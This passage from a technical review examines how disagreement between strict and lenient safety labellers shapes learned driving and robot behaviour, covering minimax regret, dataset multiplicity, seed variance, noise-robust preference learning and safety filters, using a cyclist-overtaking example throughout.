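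| Gap | Lenient score | Strict score | Lenient regret | Strict regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.25 m | −1 | −11 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 m | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The car should pass at 1.5 metres, where it loses at most 2 points whichever labeller is right. A compromise between the labellers' preferences is the worst choice because the car waits longer and still gets the full deduction.

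Caution stops being the best choice when the deduction is small enough:

| Strict deduction | Worst regret at 1.0 m | At 1.25 m | At 1.5 m | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1.5 m |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 or 1.5 m |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 m |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 m |

The switch comes at a deduction of 4 points, twice the penalty for the delay. Below 2 points, even the strict labeller's own scores favour the narrow pass. Accept/reject labels do not contain the size of the deduction, so someone has to ask for it. Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose such questions, which take the form "is this reward at least b?". In this example, it matters whether the deduction is above or below 4, but not whether it is 8 or 10.

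The case against compromise depends on the deduction being flat. If the strict labeller instead deducts 2 points for every 0.1 metres short of 1.5 metres, a gap of 1.4 metres has the smallest worst-case regret, at 1.6 points by either labeller's standard.

With the flat deduction, a car could also reach a regret of 1.6 by passing at 1.0 metre in a randomly chosen fifth of its overtakes and at 1.5 metres in the rest. Regan and Boutilier's formula allows such mixtures. But the 1.6 is an average, and one cyclist in five is passed at 1.0 metre, which has a regret of 8 by the strict standard.

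An older rule, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case score. With a deduction of 3, the worst scores are −3 at 1.0 metre and −2 at 1.5, so maximin chooses the 1.5-metre pass, whereas minimax regret chooses the 1.0-metre one. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative. Minimax regret can also be very cautious, because it ignores how many people hold each view. Suppose someone adds an extreme convention that deducts 20 points for any gap under 3.0 metres. The worst regrets become 12 at 1.0 metre, 14 at 1.5 and 8 at 3.0, so minimax regret now chooses 3.0 metres. The choice of gap therefore depends heavily on who decides which conventions are reasonable.

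A car that minimises its worst-case regret over a fixed set of conventions doesn't change its behaviour when a labelling team that uses one of those conventions replaces a team that uses another. Engineers can still correct the car by changing the set. If the company rules out the strict convention, only the lenient one is left and the best gap becomes 1.0 metre. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also allows the possible problems to differ in how the world responds to actions, which would cover a dispute over how much cars swerve.

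*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to situations instead of conventions. Suppose two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training situations, and training stops within 2% of the best possible average score. The policy can then pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as nearly optimal. If training instead keeps the worst regret over all situations below 2%, the policy is within 2% of the best under any mix of those situations. Existing methods only approximate this minimax training, and some policies in the experiments still learned the wrong goal. The guarantee also assumes a reliable reward in the rare situations, which ambiguous cases lack.

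### How else the data might have been labelled

Meyer and colleagues study invariance under the name "dataset multiplicity". They consider every dataset D′ that someone might plausibly have collected instead of the actual dataset D, and the prediction each would have led to. A prediction is ε-robust if

|prediction from D′ − prediction from D| ≤ ε, for every plausible D′

If the plausible datasets are the strict and lenient versions of the cyclist labels, the side gap is robust at ε = 0.5 metres but not at ε = 0.4 metres.

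Training a model on every possible relabelling is usually impractical. But in a least-squares linear model, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so Meyer and colleagues could find the worst case exactly by changing the most influential labels. They tested this on three prediction tasks: whether someone in Wisconsin earns more than $50,000, whether a lender approves a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7. The table gives the share of predictions that some relabelling could reverse.

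| Share of training labels in doubt | Income | Mortgage | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| 4% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 76.7% |

The ambiguous range in the cyclist example also holds 4% of the labels, but these figures exaggerate how much a change of convention could affect a classifier. They allow any 4% of labels to change, and a different 4% for each prediction, whereas a convention changes one set of labels in one direction. Such restrictions matter a lot. No prediction was safe when up to 12% of the income labels could change, but more than 60% were safe when only white people's labels could change, and only from high income to low.

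Someone must therefore decide which relabellings count as plausible, and Meyer and colleagues say that any such decision is normative. In their example, an analyst could correct a gender pay gap by raising women's salaries or by lowering men's, with different results. In driving, an engineer could treat the lenient labels, the strict labels or neither as errors.

Worst cases can also mislead. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that conflict between equally accurate models may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, and that it helps to know where the models disagree. Meyer and colleagues themselves recommend asking next what proportion of reasonable datasets would change a prediction. But for a car that always drives up to the limit its labellers set, the worst case is much the same as the typical case.

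More overlap between safe and unsafe examples does not necessarily make a model's predictions more arbitrary, either. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compared closely related datasets and found, to their surprise, that the predictions of equally good models conflict less when the classes overlap more. However, this result concerns the choice among models fitted to one dataset, and a new labelling convention can shift the predictions of all those models in the same way.

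### A relabel-and-retrain test

Meyer and colleagues assume that training on the same data always gives the same model. Reinforcement learning does not work like that, because its result also depends on the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the network's starting weights. A test of labeller differences has to separate the two effects:

1. Several careful labellers judge the same clips, and the engineers mark those on which they differ as ambiguous.
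2. The engineers make copies of the dataset that differ only in the ambiguous labels, with one copy for each convention. A further copy has the same number of labels reversed at random.
3. They repeat the whole of training on every copy, with several seeds each. If the policy produces new clips for labelling along the way, the same convention must apply to those clips.
4. They run every policy on the same clear and ambiguous scenes and record the behaviour in dispute, such as the side gap, as well as an overall score.

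The engineers then compare the difference between conventions with the variation between seeds. An invariant system shows no meaningful difference in any scene, and a system with stable clear cases shows none in the clear scenes. The engineers can also use the recorded gaps to calculate regret by each convention. An extreme convention, such as rejecting every gap under 2.5 metres, is worth adding because if even that changes nothing, the labels may have no influence on the gap.

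Small effects need many seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, gives the standard calculation. With the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it comes to roughly

seeds per convention ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference to detect. If seeds alone vary the side gap by 0.1 metres, detecting a difference of 0.1 metres takes 16 seeds per convention, and 0.05 metres takes 64. A handful would reveal a half-metre difference. It takes more to show that a car is robust, because a test with three seeds could easily miss a real effect. Engineers should fix a tolerance in advance, say 0.1 metres, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

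Three seeds are often too few even to compare learning methods. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, averaged over tasks. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two reward objectives with three seeds each, and the results differed more between runs than between objectives. For one objective, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have shown either a positive or a negative effect.

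The random seed can change how a robot does a job as well as how often it succeeds. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated robots learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which often failed on real hardware. The researchers therefore trained several policies and kept the one that handled disturbances best. A team that selects policies this way should repeat the selection for each convention, because selection may reduce or increase the difference between conventions.

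The average gap is also not enough, because a company might install just one of the trained policies in its cars. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a confidence interval around the mean shows how well researchers know the mean, and recommends reporting how much individual policies vary. If changing the labelling convention moves the gap by 0.05 metres and changing the random seed moves it by 0.2 metres, the seed makes the car's behaviour harder to predict than labeller differences do.

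Physical tests add noise. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran 1,340 trials of a low-cost arm putting a ball in a basket. When the same trained policy was tested in two blocks of ten trials, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. A difference between two blocks has to reach about six before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating trials reduces this noise but not the variation between policies trained with different seeds, so it can't replace training with more seeds. Suppose individual overtakes by one policy vary by 0.2 metres and policies from different seeds vary by 0.1 metres. Averaging 25 overtakes cuts the test noise to 0.04 metres, but the policies still differ by 0.1 metres.

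### Published tests

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of this kind on a robot or vehicle. In the closest experiment, Low and colleagues doubled a scripted labeller's limit, and the simulated robots' costs nearly doubled. They did not compare clear scenes with ambiguous ones.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, had a person stop recordings of a robot when it became unsafe. Their method marks out a region that should contain a chosen share, such as 90%, of the states in which that person would stop the robot in future. They note that the region will reflect the labeller's "level of caution". The guarantee therefore depends on one person's standard, and a stricter labeller might stop the robot much earlier.

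*Drive My Way* (2026) offers evidence that a driving model can be corrected, though with instructions instead of new labels. The model drove faster and followed other cars more closely when told to drive aggressively, and it left larger safety margins when told to drive conservatively. People who watched clips of the driving confirmed the difference.

Outside robotics, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, relabelled data and retrained models on it. They collected 2,000 items for each of four invented rules, including a dress code and a school meal policy, and had 20 people label every item under each of two conditions. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The factual questions produced more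 violations under all four rules. People who judged violations directly tended not to declare one in close cases.

The difference carried over to the trained models. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate when tested against direct judgements of violation, and they found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% random label errors or removing 50% to 95% of the data, and it was larger on contentious items. A driving company might see a similar difference if it switched from asking "was the car too close?" to asking "did the car break the rule?". These models only classified items, though, so training did not push them towards borderline cases as it does a car.

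In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested correctability in language models. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The models' answers followed the mixture, but the larger group's opinions usually made up a bigger share of the models' answers than of the training data.

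They then tried to undo a learned preference with further training. Imitating a roughly balanced set of answers restored an even split, however one-sided the model had been. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced set left the model close to its original preference, and strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to an even split. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore it with any mixture of answers. Driving programmes often train in the same order. If cars respond the same way, a company that finds its labels were too lenient may not be able to fix the driving just by adding correct labels at the later stage.

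## Tests of methods meant to reduce the sensitivity

Engineers can try to make a policy depend less on who labelled its training data by leaving out close comparisons, discarding labels that look wrong, modelling each labeller separately, or adding a filter that blocks doubtful actions. Researchers have mostly tested these methods with simulated labellers who share one hidden standard, so the results measure how well a method copes with random mistakes or missing data. The effect on a mix of strict and lenient labels has to be inferred from how each method works.

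### Choosing easier comparisons

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, describe a way to choose pairs that people can tell apart, instead of the close ones that many algorithms select. It works on stored recordings:

1. A labeller judges a random batch of pairs and marks those that are too similar to compare.
2. A neural network learns to represent each clip as a point. Training moves two clips apart if the labeller could choose between them and pulls them together if not. It also places preferred clips near each other, and does the same for rejected clips.
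3. The method measures the distance between the two clips in each new pair, and favours distances at which earlier pairs usually got a clear answer.
4. The labeller judges the selected pairs, and both the network and the reward model train again.

In the main tests, a script skipped any pair of clips whose rewards differed by less than half the average clip's reward. The table compares the method with one that picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

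| Task | Clear pairs, new method | Clear pairs, model disagreement | Result, new method | Result, model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 76% | 32% | 78% success | 57% success |
| Hammer a nail | 63% | 13% | 27% success | 15% success |
| Sweep into a hole | 69% | 26% | 68% success | 61% success |
| Walk | 47% | 16% | 796 points | 646 points |

The new method did better on all nine tasks tested. Its hammering result is still poor compared with that of a policy trained on the true reward, which succeeded 72% of the time. Success at turning the dial fell from 78% to 61% when pairs were selected only at the distances with the highest share of clear answers, probably because those pairs were too much alike.

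Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with human labellers, using 100 labels in each of three training runs on the walking task. The labellers could choose a clip in 63% of the pairs selected by the new method, compared with 53% of those selected by model disagreement. With the new method, their choices matched the hidden reward 87% of the time, compared with 67%, and the policy scored 421, compared with 266.

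The reward model never trains on the skipped pairs, so it has to extrapolate to them. In the cyclist example, this would mean leaving out every clip with a gap between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. Strict and lenient labellers agree on all the remaining clips, so the data and the car's behaviour would be invariant to which of them did the labelling. However, the limit the car learned would come from the reward model's extrapolation, and nobody would have chosen it.

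A simple classifier places its boundary about halfway between the nearest safe and unsafe examples. If these have gaps of 1.5 and 1.0 metres, the boundary falls at 1.25 metres. If close passes are rare and the widest unsafe gap on record is 0.7 metres, it falls at 1.1 metres. A large network might place it elsewhere. The boundary then depends on which examples the company happened to collect rather than on a labeller's convention, and the company can't correct it without labelling the cases it left out.

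Labellers also have to leave out the same cases, which the *DriveCritic* and *DriveJudge* teams did not do. If a lenient labeller skips only gaps between 1.0 and 1.2 metres and marks all wider gaps as safe, the data still reflects the lenient convention.

Recording close pairs as ties keeps them in training. In the tests in *RIME*, the PEBBLE algorithm did better with ties than with forced choices on three of four tasks and equally well on the fourth. With another algorithm, MRN, ties helped on one task and hurt on two, although the results varied widely between runs.

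A tie can have the same effect as a lenient label. Suppose labellers compare overtakes only for safety, and engineers add a separate reward for saving time. If labellers record a tie between gaps of 1.2 and 1.6 metres, the reward model learns to score both as equally safe, so the car passes at 1.2 metres to save time.

### Treating odd labels as errors

*RIME* assumes that a neural network learns general patterns before it memorises individual mistakes. A label that the reward model finds very improbable is therefore suspect. The method calculates a divergence for each label:

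divergence = −ln(predicted probability of that label)

Suppose the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 82%. A wrong label then has a probability of at most 18% and a divergence of at least 1.7. The method uses this reasoning to set a cut-off, and discards labels above it:

cut-off = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs

Here ρ is the largest training loss among the labels that the method accepted in its last update, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the method rejects fewer odd labels at the start. If the reward model gives a label a probability below 0.1%, the method reverses the label before training on it. To avoid filtering labels with an untrained network, the method first trains the reward model to predict how unfamiliar a situation is, which needs no labels.

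The main tests reversed between 10% and 30% of a script's answers at random. The next table shows the results at 30%, averaged over five runs.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 points | 741 points |
| Quadruped | 125 points | 301 points |
| Button press | 22% success | 80% success |
| Hammer | 9% success | 59% success |

This protection needs more labels. With 30% errors, the score on Walker was 493 points with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000. On Hammer, 20,000 labels gave a success rate of 2%, and the result in the table took 80,000 labels.

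Another test used labels from the myopic script, which departs systematically from the hidden reward by giving more weight to the end of each clip. RIME scored higher than PEBBLE on all four tasks, though only by 0.2 percentage points on Button press. Every label in a run came from the same script, so the test did not include a minority of labellers with a different rule.

In one test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. The researchers told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's scoring formula, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. The paper calls the mismatches errors, but some may reflect the students' own ideas of a good backflip, since the designer of the drone's scoring formula contradicted that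 formula about as often.

This method can treat a consistent minority's answers as errors. Suppose labellers disagree on 4% of comparisons, and 60% of labellers are lenient. Suppose also that the model gives the lenient answer a 60% probability on those comparisons and is nearly certain on all others. A lenient answer then has a divergence of 0.51 and a strict one 0.92. With the published settings, the cut-off is about 0.96 early in training and 0.68 later, so the method keeps every answer at first and later discards only the strict ones.

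The cut-off rises again after an update with no strict answers, so strict answers may return later, but they would count for less than their numbers justify. If this halved their weight, their share would fall from 40% to 25%, and the car in the earlier three-manoeuvre example would switch from the wide pass to the narrow one.

### A cap on the number of false labels

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with all the rewards a network could represent and removes those that contradict the labels, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. It handles labels in batches, typically of ten, and gives each candidate reward one vote for every label it matches. If all ten labels are right, the true reward gets ten votes, so the method can remove any candidate with fewer.

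To allow for mistakes, engineers set a cap on the share of false labels in a batch. With a cap of 20%, a candidate reward is kept if it matches at least eight of the ten labels in a batch. The true reward is then always kept as long as no batch contains more than two false labels. Since the method cannot list every possible reward, it uses a sample of 16 networks. A pair goes to the labeller only if at least five of the 16 disagree with the others about it.

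The researchers tested batch cutting on simulated robots against a baseline that learns rewards the same way as PEBBLE. They reversed a random selection of answers in each batch. On the walking task, the baseline fell from 444 points with no answers reversed to 277 with 30% reversed, while batch cutting fell from 459 to 417. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, the baseline fell from 143 to 43 and batch cutting from 138 to 111.

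In these tests, the cap equalled the true error rate, which engineers would not normally know. Setting the cap too high seems fairly harmless, since a 30% cap worked about as well as a 20% cap when 20% of the walking labels were wrong. A cap of zero made the results much worse.

Errors may also be spread less evenly across batches in practice. If each of ten labels independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches contain more than two errors. According to the theory, one such batch is enough to permanently remove the true reward.

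The guarantee assumes that there is one true reward. Suppose a batch contains ten disputed pairs, with six lenient answers and four strict ones. A cap of 20% removes both the lenient and the strict reward, because neither fits eight answers. A reward that fits eight answers through some irrelevant feature of the clips might survive instead. A cap of 40% keeps the lenient reward and removes the strict one. A cap of 60% keeps both, but the labels rule out very little. Like the size of a penalty, the cap determines how large a minority must be to count.

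### Modelling each labeller separately

A robot that puts away dishes should follow its household's habits, and households store their plates in different places. Poddar, Wan and colleagues use this example to argue against one pooled reward in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). In their method, an encoder network takes several labelled pairs from one person and produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that represents that person's preferences. The reward model then scores each behaviour using z, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into predicted preferences.

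Training aims to make the scores predict the person's answers and to keep the distribution of z close to a common starting distribution unless the answers give a reason to move it. The second aim stops the encoder from memorising individual labels. A single policy also takes z as an input, so it can behave differently for different people. The method needs only a record of which answers came from the same person, not personal details.

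A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can identify a strict labeller. Suppose 40% of labellers are strict, and that on a disputed pair a strict labeller prefers the wide pass 95% of the time and a lenient one 5% of the time. One vote for the wide pass raises the probability that the labeller is strict from 40% to 93%. If one of the options were a collision, the vote would not change this probability, because everyone would give the same answer. Poddar and colleagues use the uncertainty in z to choose informative questions.

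The researchers tested the method on three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks. Policies trained on one pooled reward failed by every group's standard, whereas the method recovered the separate rewards and improved performance. On the language tasks, it outperformed earlier approaches by 10% to 25%. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, one person's scores can come out on a much larger scale than another's and disrupt the training of a shared policy. The researchers solved this problem by keeping the scores within fixed bounds.

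Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, apply a similar idea to safety limits. In their example, some diners would let a restaurant robot come within a foot or two, while others would want it to stay further away. Their robot repeatedly plans a few steps ahead within a learned safety limit. The user corrects it with a direction, such as "left", and need not say how far. Each correction rules out some possible limits. In simulated games and a test with a real robot arm pouring water, a few tens of corrections were enough to learn the limit.

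The method guarantees that the robot will either learn a suitable limit within a known number of corrections or report that no limit it can represent fits. This report might reveal a conflict if two people with incompatible limits corrected the same robot, but the method assumes one user whose standard varies only slightly. It also assumes that corrections arrive while the robot is still safe.

For a car, separate models preserve the disagreement and make the driving easier to correct, because engineers can choose a different z without collecting new labels. The engineers can also calculate regret by each labeller's standard. But someone still has to choose z. The owner of a kitchen can reasonably decide where the plates go, but a narrow overtake mostly endangers the cyclist, who neither owns the car nor labels its data. If each passenger's own labels set z, a lenient passenger's car would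 pass cyclists at 1.0 metre. Averaging over all the labellers would bring back the problems of pooling.

The common starting distribution also favours typical labellers when there are few labels. Someone with an unusual but consistent standard may look average until they have judged several disputed cases.

### Warnings with a guaranteed miss rate

A warning system can put an upper limit on the share of unsafe cases it misses without changing the labels. Feldman and colleagues build one using conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks. Each time the labeller stops a recording because it is unsafe, the system stores the robot's position, speed and orientation. It later warns whenever the robot comes close enough to one of these stored states.

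To decide what counts as close enough, suppose the labeller has stopped 25 recordings. The system measures how far each stopped state is from its nearest neighbour among the other 24. If the next unsafe state arises under the same conditions, it is no more likely to be unusually isolated than any of the earlier ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in a ranking. The system sorts the 25 distances and uses number k as its warning distance:

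k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Here N is the number of stops and ε is the share of unsafe cases that the system may miss. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 20%, k is 21. The new state lies within the 21st smallest distance with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data, but with 25 stops the guaranteed miss rate cannot be below 1/26, or about 4%. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of recordings, so a particular warning system may do somewhat worse.

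A warning only helps if the robot can respond usefully. In one simulation, a four-rotor drone hit obstacles in 52% of flights. Collisions fell to 14% of flights when the researchers had the drone switch to following an earlier safe flight whenever its plan triggered a warning. When they instead made the suspect region a permanent obstacle, the drone still collided in 32% of flights, often at the corners of obstacles. The changed policy made new mistakes in places where the labeller had never stopped a recording, and the guarantee no longer covered those mistakes.

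For the hardware test, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 because the drone flew too close over a table, through a ladder, or too near a gate. The researchers chose a miss rate of 9.6%, which should leave about 5% of flights unsafe (0.52 × 0.096) if the backup always works. The real drone then made 30 flights, five on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table and did not fly through the ladder, and its warning score rose above the threshold only occasionally.

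These flights show that one person's labels can change how a real robot moves. They are too few to confirm the 5% figure, since even after 30 flights with no unsafe ones, the true unsafe rate could be as high as about 10%. The comparison flights with the original policy were simulated.

The guarantee covers only what the labeller would have stopped, so cars trained on different labellers' stops can have the same guarantee and behave very differently. Suppose half of the overtakes that a strict labeller would stop have gaps between 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and a lenient labeller would allow these. A system trained on the lenient labeller's stops could miss all of them and still meet a 90% guarantee by that labeller's standard, so it might catch as few as 45% of the overtakes that the strict labeller would stop.

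For teams with several labellers, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a warning region from each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it covers. If both regions cover about the promised share, the team can pool the data. Otherwise it can keep the regions separate and give a warning whenever the robot enters either one. This satisfies both people but causes more interruptions, and the stricter labeller's judgement decides when they disagree.

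Pooling is riskier if the mix of labellers may change. Under the paper's bound, if the share of stops from strict labellers rises from 40% to 60%, a 90% guarantee based on 25 stops could fall to about 55% in the worst case. In a related simulation, changing how often the drone met each obstacle had little effect as long as the recordings included collisions with all of them. The miss rate rose sharply when one kind of collision was missing from the recordings.

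### Filters that block doubtful actions

A safety filter replaces a risky action with a safer one instead of only warning about it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built one on a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action. Such a network can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations missing from its training data, so the researchers trained several predictors and measured how much they disagreed. The filter avoids situations where the predictors disagree strongly, just as it avoids known dangers.

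They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and predictor disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
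| Known failures and a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter in the third row halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the arm's actions. The cruder measure, which also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

This filter responds to gaps in what the world model has learned, not to disagreement between labellers. If the training data contain thousands of overtakes at 1.2 metres, all the predictors will give similar final positions for the car and the cyclist. The filter will then not block the overtake, even if half the labellers call it unsafe.

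*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how many safe actions such filters block. A filter usually works from a compressed summary of the camera image, so it must treat a safe and an unsafe scene alike if their summaries are nearly the same. The researchers grouped similar summaries and actions into cells and defined the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 40 of 100 safe actions share cells with unsafe ones, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every unsafe action must also block at least those 40 safe ones.

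In the test, a planner steered a ball through a maze with a block that only the camera could detect. The researchers compared three sources for the summary and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Source of the summary | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| The planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
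| A world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate network's filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and collisions fell from 48% to 7%. The planner runs used a slightly different version of this network's classifier, which had blocked 19% of safe actions in the earlier test. All three filters blocked more safe actions when set to be more cautious. At a permitted miss rate of 0.2%, the first filter blocked 67% of safe actions and the separate network's filter blocked 28%. At 20%, all three blocked about 4%.

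A low overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one kind of unsafe action. The filter based on the planner's world model accepted about 2% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. Its summary did not record where the block was. A car's filter could likewise meet its overall target and still accept too many unsafe overtakes.

Mootz and colleagues took their labels from simulated contact, so nobody could dispute them. Human labellers can give two identical overtakes opposite labels, and no better camera summary can separate them. In the cyclist example, 400 of the 10,000 clips show disputed gaps. If 40% of labellers are strict, those clips get 160 "unsafe" labels and 240 "safe" ones. If another 1,000 clips show overtakes that everyone calls unsafe, accepting all the disputed overtakes would mean accepting 160 of the 1,160 clips labelled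 unsafe, or 14%.

A filter with a permitted miss rate of 2% must therefore block nearly all of the disputed overtakes, including most of the 240 that labellers accepted. At a permitted rate of 20%, it can let all the disputed overtakes through. Like the cut-off for pooled labels, the permitted miss rate determines whether the car follows the strict or the lenient convention.

At the lower setting, the filter makes the car's behaviour less sensitive to small changes in the labelling team, because even a small minority of strict labellers can block narrow passes. It may also keep worst-case regret low when strict labellers object strongly and waiting does little harm. But the guarantee depends on having a safe alternative action. The ball could always brake, but a car that brakes halfway through an overtake may be stranded in the oncoming lane. The filters were also calibrated on random actions,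 and the paper leaves actions chosen by a planner to future work.

### Clearer written instructions

All of these methods start with labels that already contain disagreement, some of which better instructions might prevent. The best before-and-after evidence on driving labels comes from the FluidTest project, where two researchers' labels moved closer to a colleague's once the guidance included more worked examples. This involved a few people on one project, and nobody trained planners on the earlier and later labels to compare the driving. The backflip labels that students gave for *RIME* show how often people with minimal instructions can depart from a formula. No second group received detailed criteria, so the results don't measure how much such criteria would have helped.

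In theory, a written limit could replace differences in labellers' conventions with ordinary measurement error. Suppose the company tells everyone to reject gaps under 1.5 metres, and labellers' estimates from the video are typically off by 0.2 metres in either direction. They will reject about 84% of overtakes at 1.3 metres, 50% at 1.5 metres and 16% at 1.7 metres, so a model with a 50% cut-off learns the intended limit. If the company requires 90% acceptance, the car leaves about 1.76 metres, but changing the labellers no longer changes that distance as long as the new team estimates equally well.

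A numerical threshold does not prevent mistakes that all the labellers share. If they are told to accept overtakes with a gap of at least 1.5 metres, but the camera lens makes every gap look 0.2 metres wider, the whole team will accept overtakes at 1.3 metres, and their high agreement will give no sign of a problem. Some judgements are also hard to put into numbers, such as how long a car may reasonably stay in the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry.

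If a company switches to a stricter rule partway through a project, the old labels still follow the old rule. Training on 60% old labels and 40% new ones then has much the same effect as using a team with 60% lenient labellers and 40% strict ones. The company would have to relabel the disputed clips or remove them. It could avoid some of this work by asking labellers to record the estimated gap as well as their verdict. Engineers could then apply a limit of 1.0 or 1.5 metres to those estimates and retrain the car without having the clips watched again.
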